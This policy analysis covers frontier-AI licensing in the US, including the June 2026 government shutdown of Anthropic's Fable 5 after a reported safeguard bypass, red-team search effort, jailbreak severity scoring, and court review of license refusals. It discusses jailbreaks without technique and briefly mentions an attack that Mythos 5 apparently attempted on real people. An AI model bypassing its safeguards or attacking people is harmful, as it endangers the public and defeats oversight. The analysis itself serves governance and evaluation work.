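Incumbents could gain more by shaping the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its measures of recursive self-improvement (RSI) with their help and data. In Khan's words, "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous." CAISI needs some help from the companies because they have the models and much of the expertise. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final decision on what they contain. The companies' self-interest justifies those precautions,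 but it is a weak reason to reject the plans outright, since OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the first companies to face the new duties.

### Models that never reach the public

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, criticizes the focus on checking models before release. She told Axios that companies want to launch quickly, so any test or approval required before a launch could easily be rushed. Employees can also misuse a model, or a rival state can steal it, before it is released. She wants the most capable models inside each company assessed regularly, perhaps every quarter.

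The objection is especially strong for automated AI research, because a company can use a model to build its successor without selling the first model. An evaluation triggered by release would come after that work was done.

Both plans partly address this. OpenAI would also require periodic assessments by certified outsiders, with "highly capable internal deployments" among the first priorities. But CAISI would first have to write the standards and certify the assessors, and the results would inform policymakers without stopping anything. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would cover internal models substantially riskier than the ones the company sells. But if Alder started using such a model the day after publishing a report, almost six months could pass before the next one. Toner's schedule would cut that to about three months.

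A fixed schedule also removes the pressure of a launch date, which helps when evaluators need time for a larger trial. But that pressure also pushes companies to finish their tests, as drug companies' overdue studies suggest. Congress could get both benefits by requiring quarterly assessments and blocking a company's next release until the latest assessment was complete. Anthropic's proposed ban on further models would already allow something close to this.

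## The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the US Commerce Department barred the company from providing its two newest models to foreign nationals without a license. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Before Anthropic restored them, OpenAI also limited the release of its next model at the government's request. The United States now had something close to a licensing requirement for frontier models, although an executive order signed on June 2 had disclaimed one.

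### An order that disclaimed licensing

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. It directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose.

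The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. It adds that a voluntary review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short.

The order's clause ruling out any licensing requirement limits only what officials may do under the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used export controls, although it is unsettled whether they cover people who use a model on American servers.

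### The withdrawal and the return

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behavior.

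Amazon researchers then reported a way around the safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and a 24-hour scramble followed. It ended when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The order in the letter took effect immediately and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

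Accounts differ on when the models came back, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

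According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer couldn't check its own model against that standard.

### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the account of David Sacks, the main source for the government's side. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the bypass, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. Sacks considered the flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. A senior White House official anonymously told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ..." (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent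 it sets*).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said that the government's letter gave no specifics, that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which makes the government's alarm easier to understand. But it also reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders backed the company on this point in an open letter.

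No independent body has publicly established which account is right. It is still unclear whether any third party validated Amazon's findings before the order, what else the technique might have unlocked, and whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. The public knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic, which says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own testers approved of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. CAISI was in a poor position to clear this up. Two days before the shutdown, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the center to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models.

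### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested this, and Sam Altman called it "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which quotes these statements, argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. OpenAI's motives can't be confirmed from outside, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight.

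In early August, officials finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House decided to show the final version only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials presented it at a meeting but didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so participants have had to rely on memory.

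The known details come from people briefed on those meetings, who told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who had used them. Various officials would take part, rather than a single office. In September, one source summed up the definition of a covered model to Axios as "you know what I mean", and sources said companies still didn't know whom to approach or who would review their models.

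The framework also leaves out open models. This is a strange choice on precautionary grounds, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours.

Pressure to publish the framework had little effect. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to release it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". By early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

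### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and a White House task force agreed on some. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also lists January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.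 The accord is public, unlike the framework, but it doesn't make any release depend on what the safety teams and auditors find. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding.

### Which faults came from the tests

Critics of licensing warned that approvals and refusals would be arbitrary without a valid test. Most of what went wrong with the June order had little to do with testing, although the order appears to fit that warning. If Lutnick had had a flawless test and followed the same procedure, he could still have sent a letter without reasons and ignored an equally dangerous model from another company.

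| Fault | Would a valid test have fixed it? | Would a better procedure have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could show how dangerous the bypass was | Yes | Partly, by making both sides produce their evidence |
| Officials had no published level of danger at which to act | No, because someone still has to choose the level | Yes |
| The letter gave no specific reasons | No | Yes |
| Officials reportedly had no plans to control comparable models | No | Yes, with a rule on equal treatment |
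| Anthropic got no independent hearing before the order took effect | No | Yes |
| A restriction on foreign nationals cut off every user | No | Yes, with narrower remedies |

The first fault is the critics' strongest evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments therefore have no agreed standard for when to act. Both sides could read the same report and disagree on whether it was a weapon or routine defensive work.

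The lack of criteria made this worse. If the Commerce Department's rule was that models may have no known bypass, every frontier model would probably fail. Anthropic says all safeguards in the industry are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that such a standard would essentially halt new releases. A test that every model fails amounts to a full ban, and applying it to only one company is arbitrary even if the test result is correct. A written rule would have exposed this problem before anyone lost access.

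Whether officials singled Anthropic out is less clear. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. But the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests a wider policy, which is how *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) describes it. OpenAI got a request and a 12-day limited preview, while Anthropic got an order that took effect at once. However, GPT-5.6 was not yet on the market, and delaying a release is easier than recalling a model. The Center for American Progress, though very critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Published findings would have let outsiders judge whether the two cases deserved different treatment.

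### An arbitrary gate or a missing statute

Opponents of licensing can cite the June shutdown as evidence of how officials use power over releases. Officials acted within about a day, on a private report from another AI company, against a developer their colleagues disliked. The Center for American Progress, which itself wants a law, imagines that under secret rules the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

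Others conclude that the country needs a law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the "worst version" of a licensing regime, arbitrary and imposed after the fact, but says the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington is going to turn frontier models on and off. Anthropic also asked for a statutory process, which it had favored before the shutdown. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

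The episode supports the second reading better, but only up to a point. Officials had no published criteria, so the shutdown can't show that officials with criteria would be just as arbitrary. The absence of a licensing law also didn't protect Anthropic, which weakens the case for opposing such a law to limit government discretion. However, a statute could fix only the procedural faults. If Congress let officials block any model that poses an "unacceptable risk", those officials could write careful findings, hold a hearing and still have no reliable way to tell which models qualify. A hostile administration could also use a vague statute against a company it disliked, with more legal authority than it had in June.

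The shutdown also offers some support for precaution, because the delay produced information. In those 18 days, Anthropic compared Fable with other models, CAISI tested the safeguards, and Anthropic closed the reported gap. But most of this work didn't require cutting off every customer in the world. Officials could have asked for tighter filters during the tests, although according to Sacks, they did ask for a fix and Anthropic refused.

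### Rasser's review agency

In July, Rasser proposed a system that would give the government options between doing nothing and a shutdown. He is a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technology and national security. He argues that evaluating a model and having the authority to act on the result are separate problems, and that Congress has to solve both. In his view, a government that can evaluate models but has no authority to act on the results will resort to unsuitable emergency powers. If it has the authority but no credible evaluator, it will impose penalties based on unchecked claims.

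Rasser would turn CAISI into an independent agency. Every frontier model would go through a 30-day review before release, with third-party validation and written findings. He calls the review a mandatory gate and thinks it would add little delay, because most of it could run alongside the tests companies already do.

For credible and acute threats, the agency could also start a 72-hour emergency review. Its staff would check one specific claim against what they had learned in the earlier review, rather than evaluate the whole model again, and issue a temporary order if necessary. Independent validation would follow, with a written determination within 30 days.

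The remedy would depend on the finding. Rasser doesn't specify what evidence each step would need, but the last column lists the minimum his categories imply.

| Finding | Remedy | What officials would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring | The technique works |
| Moderate help with misuse | Release with conditions, narrower access and more logging | The model helps attackers more than the tools they already have |
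| High-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes | The model has the capability, and a bypass reaches it |
| Acute national security threat | Emergency order, classified review and escalation across agencies | Serious harm is likely soon |

The government would carry the burden of proof throughout. No restriction could last without an independently validated finding and a written determination, and orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. Courts would review the result. The 30-day review would therefore work more like the drug law of 1938 than like the gate Rasser calls it. If the evidence were inconclusive on day 30, the developer could presumably release the model.

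Rasser also wants protections against capture by industry or politicians:

- fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders
- findings that the public can read
- several competing evaluators, with rules on conflicts of interest
- money from Congress instead of industry fees
- outside review by the Government Accountability Office, and an expiry date unless Congress renews the agency.

He claims that the risk of capture would be "strictly less" than it is now, when outcomes depend on which chief executive can call which cabinet secretary. This overstates the case because the agency would have power over every frontier release, giving industry and politicians many more decisions to influence than the handful made so far. His protections would probably still make each decision fairer.

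The agency would also need far more people than CAISI has. If five developers each submitted six models a year, it would have two or three under review at any time, and it would also have to handle any emergencies. Rasser points to proposals for $100 million a year in funding and suggests borrowing experts from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories.

He hopes allies would eventually recognize the agency's reviews, so companies wouldn't have to repeat them in every country. A respected review might help American companies sell their models abroad, whereas unpredictable shutdowns push customers toward Chinese alternatives. This is plausible, but allies would first have to believe the agency was independent of the administration that shut down Fable.

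Rasser's timetable might not have been faster. A temporary order could last about a month before the written determination was due, whereas the actual controls lasted 18 days. The improvement would have been narrower remedies and written reasons. The advance review might not have prevented the crisis either, since the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch and Amazon's report still arrived within days of it.

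### Whether officials could prove their case

The easiest thing to prove is that a reported bypass works. If evaluators try it 20 times and succeed 15 times, the true success rate is probably between about 50 and 90 percent. They could run this test in an afternoon. A failed safeguard is strong evidence, so officials could often justify the mildest remedy.

They could also check whether the bypass gives attackers anything new. In June, Anthropic did this by giving the same task to other models, and an independent evaluator could probably have repeated that comparison within 72 hours. If the results had matched Anthropic's, Rasser's first step would have applied, and the company would have had to patch the flaw and monitor use while Fable 5 stayed on the market.

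But this comparison would cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. Evaluators would have to search for anything else the technique could unlock, and a short search misses a lot. In a hypothetical case where testers need an average of 2,000 hours to find a serious bypass, ten people working 12 hours a day for three days would put in 360 hours and have about a 17 percent chance of finding it. In a 30-day review with 22 eight-hour working days, they would put in 1,760 hours and have about a 59 percent chance.

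Putting the burden of proof on the developer would create the opposite problem. If testers spend 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, they can be 95 percent confident only that people will find fewer than one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of similar effort. If 10,000 people each tried for an hour, they might still find several. No developer could prove that a model with hundreds of millions of users has no serious jailbreak, and Anthropic doesn't think perfect resistance to jailbreaks is possible today. This is a good reason to make the government show a specific problem before it withdraws a model.

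Officials would also need a way to rank the problems they found. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 3. One jailbreak gets 3 for added capability and 1 for each of the others, while another gets 0 for added capability and 2 for each of the others. Both total 6, but the second gives attackers no new capability. Someone has to decide how much each score counts and what total justifies a restriction, and if the companies do, they will be setting the standard for their own models.

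The burden is much harder to meet outside cybersecurity. Officials could not show that the model was probably over the limit with only the results of the 40-volunteer trial, and they could hardly run the larger trial in 30 days. They could rarely prove a risk of losing control unless a model had already misbehaved. Rasser's gate would mostly stop cybersecurity risks, and models whose dangers are harder to test would usually go on sale after a month.

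A lower standard of proof could reduce this problem without shifting the burden of proof to developers. Congress could let officials order minor or temporary measures on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for anything longer. It would have to write those standards into the law, because an official who could choose them case by case would have almost as much freedom as Lutnick had in June.

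## How courts would review a refusal

On June 23, 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was still offline, Legion LegalTech sued the US government over the order behind the shutdown. The San Jose company builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on top of Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada, so the order covered them directly. Under the law behind that order, judges have unusually little to review. A licensing statute would probably give them much more, though how much would depend on a few words in the statute.

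### Legion's lawsuit

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* asks the federal district court in Washington to set the order aside. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not recover the competitive position it lost during a suspension. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Anthropic did not join the suit.

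The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion filed. No ruling in the case has been widely reported, and it is unclear whether the suit is still pending. Federal courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over, and Legion regained access on July 1. Legion could point to *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government had removed him from it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Even if that argument works, a restriction that lasts 18 days will usually end before a judge rules on it.

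### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Legion's main argument depends on what counts as an export, such as whether a developer exports anything when a model in Virginia answers a prompt from someone in Toronto.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives such a release, while a customer sees only the model's answers. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

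The department's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, training its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, access is a slow kind of release. The essay compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison works well for users inside the United States but is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an ordinary export.

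Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build something like a cyberattack tool. But the government's letter named two models, not a category of answers. It also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted every foreign national, including Canadians. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. Tech Policy Press describes a more general problem, that these rules were built around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, while a hosted model is a service that anyone can call at any time.

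Legion therefore seems to have the better reading of the regulations, but that may not be enough to win.

### Why export decisions mostly escape review

Anyone harmed by a federal agency's decision can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 and argue that the decision was illegal or badly reasoned. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the APA, including the sections on public comment and judicial review. There are good reasons for the exemption, since export controls often rest on secret intelligence and have to take effect before the goods leave. But it also prevents Legion from asking a judge to set the order aside merely because the evidence was thin or a tighter filter would have been enough.

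Legion can still bring constitutional claims and argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers. The U.S. Supreme Court compared the latter claim to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The challenger has to show, roughly, that the agency did something a statute specifically forbids, and a debatable reading of "release" doesn't meet that standard. A judge could therefore leave the order in place even if they thought that access to Fable is probably not an export.

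Only one of Legion's arguments points to a specific prohibition. The emergency-powers law behind many sanctions bars the government from controlling "informational materials", and Legion says Fable's output qualifies. But the letter cited the export-control statute, which has no such limit.

The department has regularly used private letters of this kind to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had criticized the June 2 executive order a few days earlier for relying on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking. An administration that doesn't want to defend its evidence has a good reason to prefer export law to a licensing statute. Congress could rule out export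 law by making the licensing statute the only legal route, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do.

### The arbitrary-and-capricious test

Unless Congress copied the export exemption, a developer refused a license could sue under the APA. The court would have to set the refusal aside if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on this standard is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal auto safety agency had required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts, but it repealed the requirement in 1981. Most carmakers had planned to use belts that passengers could detach, and the agency repealed the rule because it no longer expected enough people to leave them attached. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the decision back because the agency had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

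Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the test from that case to AI licensing. A decision fails if the agency

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignored an important part of the problem
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence
- reached a conclusion too implausible to come from expertise or a difference of opinion.

They conclude that an AI regulator would need to support its criteria with evidence, apply them consistently, and have a reasonable basis for finding that a particular model had failed.

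Nothing on this list requires a valid test. The justices in *State Farm* accepted that the available data often don't settle a question and that officials must then use their judgment. But they added that an agency can't justify its choice just by reciting "substantial uncertainty"; it must explain why the uncertainty supports that choice over another. An AI authority could therefore refuse a license on imperfect evidence, but it would lose in court if it cited only the general danger of AI.

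Winning such a case might do a developer little good. A judge considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time and, if they are inadequate, usually sends the decision back to the agency instead of granting the license. If Alder, the hypothetical company, won after a year, its model would be nearly obsolete, and the authority could still refuse again with a better explanation. Court review would mostly improve the authority's later decisions and would rarely get the disputed model licensed in time.

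Mark and Scher worry more about speed. New test criteria would usually count as a rule, and a significant rule goes through up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review. That adds seven or eight months to the time it takes to write the rule. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this process. They are right that a test could be out of date before it takes effect, but the comment period is when outside scientists could point out that a test doesn't predict anything. A shorter comment period, perhaps two weeks, would preserve more of that scrutiny than an exemption.

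### Precaution before proof

American courts have, within limits, let agencies act before anyone proved harm. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let it restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. No single study showed that lead from car exhaust was making people ill, partly because people also took in lead from food, water and paint. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the lead limits by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that danger comes before harm, so a law against danger is precautionary by nature. The agency could therefore draw conclusions from many suggestive studies without proving each step from exhaust pipe to illness. He also wrote that it could act on "a lesser risk of a greater harm", which is close to the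 argument for licensing AI.

Four years later, in the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a workplace limit on a chemical that causes leukemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted exposure from 10 parts per million to 1, though most of its evidence concerned much higher exposures. It assumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe and set the lowest limit it thought industry could meet. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, said that "safe" does not mean risk-free, and that the agency first had to find that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from chlorinated water could not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from gasoline vapors might well be. The limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for a major biological weapons risk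 falls between the two, though it applies to a catastrophe rather than one person's death.

These two decisions conflict less than people often assume. Stevens did not require scientific certainty, and he let the agency use cautious assumptions if some reputable science supported them. OSHA lost because it skipped the finding, whereas EPA made one from weak evidence and explained it. An AI authority that says only "we can't rule out a catastrophe" is in OSHA's position, but it is closer to EPA's if it can point to staged attacks, trials with novices and incidents such as the attack that Mythos 5 attempted on real people.

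Judges are most reluctant to interfere when an agency makes scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although nobody had yet built a permanent storage site. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption because the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and was predicting "at the frontiers of science", where a court should be "at its most deferential".

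That deference helped the commission license reactors, so it doesn't necessarily favor precaution. It would protect an authority that approved a model on weak evidence as much as one that refused it. Refusals would probably reach court more often than approvals, because a refused developer has an obvious loss, while a member of the public who fears an approved model may struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require.

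The European Union has a similar limit on precaution and states it more openly. In 1998 it banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Its scientific advisers had not found an immediate risk. The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued, and in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002) the EU's Court of First Instance held that officials may not take precautions against a purely hypothetical risk based on scientifically untested conjecture. They may, however, act before they know the full extent of a risk if the available data provide adequate evidence of it. Pfizer lost because there was some evidence that resistance could pass to humans, and the EU institutions had explained why they departed from their advisers' view.

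Under the same approach, AI help with biological weapons would probably qualify as a supported risk. Extinction through loss of control is a harder case. Researchers have observed some of the behavior it would require, but the steps from that behavior to extinction are still largely conjecture.

### What Loper Bright changed

For forty years, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reading persuasive, particularly if it is thorough and the agency has held it consistently.

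The justices did not change the deference that courts give agencies on facts and policy. They also accepted that Congress can leave a choice to an agency, for instance by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". So if an AI law required models to be "safe", a judge would decide whether that means free of significant risk, but the authority would still largely decide whether Alder's model poses such a risk. An AI authority should not count on the deference that the AEC got in the Fermi 1 case, so Congress would need to specify in the law which safety findings can wait.

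### One refusal under three laws

Suppose the authority gives Alder's new model a written exam on how to rescue failed laboratory experiments. The model scores 72 percent, the authority refuses a license because the score is above its cutoff of 60 percent, and Alder sues. Biologists wrote the exam carefully, but nobody has shown that models with higher scores help novices more in a real laboratory. Alder also submitted the trial with 40 volunteers, which was inconclusive.

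If the law requires a developer to show that its model is "safe" to get a license, the authority has a good chance of defending a refusal in court. It doesn't need to prove that the exam predicts harm. It can write that "safe" means free of significant risk, that a score of 72 raises serious doubt, and that 40 volunteers are too few to remove that doubt, though about 730 might be enough. If it writes instead that the score proves the model is dangerous, it goes beyond its evidence, and a judge may well set the refusal aside.

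E-cigarette regulation provides a recent precedent for refusing approval because evidence is missing. A company that wants to sell a new e-cigarette has to show the FDA that doing so is appropriate for public health. The FDA rejected applications for flavored products because the makers had no strong evidence that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the attraction to young people. The makers complained that the agency had changed its mind about what evidence it wanted. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. But the justices compared the refusals closely with the agency's earlier guidance, so the AI authority's record should show that Alder knew about the exam and the cutoff in advance.

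If the law lets the authority refuse a license only when it finds an "unreasonable risk", the authority has to do much more. It must estimate, at least roughly, how likely a catastrophe is given the score, and compare that with what people lose if the model stays off the market. With the invented losses used earlier, 1000 and 5, a 2 percent chance of danger means an expected loss of 20 from release and 4.9 from refusal, so refusal looks reasonable. But if a filter that adds a loss of 0.1 removes nine-tenths of the risk, releasing the model with the filter has an expected loss of only 2.1, and refusal is the wrong choice. EPA lost its asbestos ban in court partly because it had not properly considered less burdensome options, and the agency in the airbag case lost because of the same kind of omission.

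The authority also has to explain where the 2 percent came from. It might have given the exam to five older models, run trials with novices on each, and found that the models with higher scores usually helped the novices more. Five models is a small sample, but the court in *Ethyl* accepted this kind of suggestive evidence. If the authority had only the score, it would probably lose.

Under the third law, the authority must grant a license once the developer has completed the required precautions. If the exam isn't on the list of precautions, an authority that refuses a license because of the score has relied on a factor Congress did not intend it to consider, and it loses in court however worrying the score is. The list could instead require a pathogen filter and verified users for any model that scores above 60 on the exam. The authority would then have to show only that the model scored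 72 and that Alder had not installed the filter.

| Wording | What the record would need | Refusal based on the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must show the model is "safe" | A definition of significant risk, notice of the cutoff, and reasons why Alder's evidence leaves a serious doubt | Probably upheld if the authority explains the doubt |
| Authority must find an "unreasonable risk" | A reasoned estimate of the danger, the benefits lost, and why milder measures would not be enough | Probably set aside |
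| "Required precautions completed" | Proof that a listed precaution is missing | Set aside, unless the score triggers a precaution that Alder omitted |

Critics of licensing should find the first row troubling. A judge would check whether the authority had explained its decision and treated Alder like other applicants, but would be reluctant to decide whether the test predicts harm. A refusal could therefore be lawful even if the test identified dangerous models no better than chance. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the authority to publish any evidence it has that a test predicts harm, and to review the test every year.

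### Refusals based on national security

Courts will probably defer more to an authority that cites secret intelligence than to one that cites a laboratory test. On September 25, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, a divided panel found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security.

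A month earlier, a federal judge in California had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same dispute, though about a designation under a different law. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the judge found no credible threat behind the designation, only retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the administration. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

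The September ruling shows deference, but it is a weak guide to licensing. The Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, which governments have wide freedom to do, while a refused license stops a company from selling to anyone. The California ruling suggests that a security claim could fail if there is evidence that officials wanted to punish the company. Written findings and equal treatment of comparable models would help an honest authority answer that charge.

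### Major questions after the tariff ruling

An administration might try to license AI models under an old law, without waiting for Congress. The main obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which the U.S. Supreme Court used in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to block a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. The doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is such a matter, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. They also think the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to make developers report to the government, is a poor basis for licensing, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense, not to keep products off the market.

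The reach of the major questions doctrine became less certain in February 2026, when the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs (Barbero and Dixon, 2026, *Lessons From Justices' Split On Major Questions Doctrine*). Only three justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the dissenters argued that it doesn't apply to foreign affairs at all. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that Congress tends to give presidents broader powers in that field, so a broad reading of the statute is less surprising there (*Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*). *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) considers the doctrine's future far from settled.

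For AI, the outcome depends heavily on whether a court sees a restriction as foreign or domestic policy. The June order was an export control, which would put it within the dissenters' exception, but it also took a product away from every American customer. A court that saw it mainly as domestic regulation could ask the Commerce Department to show that Congress had clearly authorized it to license access to AI models, which the department would have trouble doing.

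Justice Gorsuch argues that the major questions doctrine protects Congress, because without it resourceful officials would exploit any doubt in an old law to claim new powers (discussed in Amar 2026, *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*). The June shutdown fits that description fairly well. Brookings has published the opposite view, that the ruling in the coal case weakens agencies just as AI makes them more necessary. That concern is strongest for dangers nobody foresaw when the statute passed.

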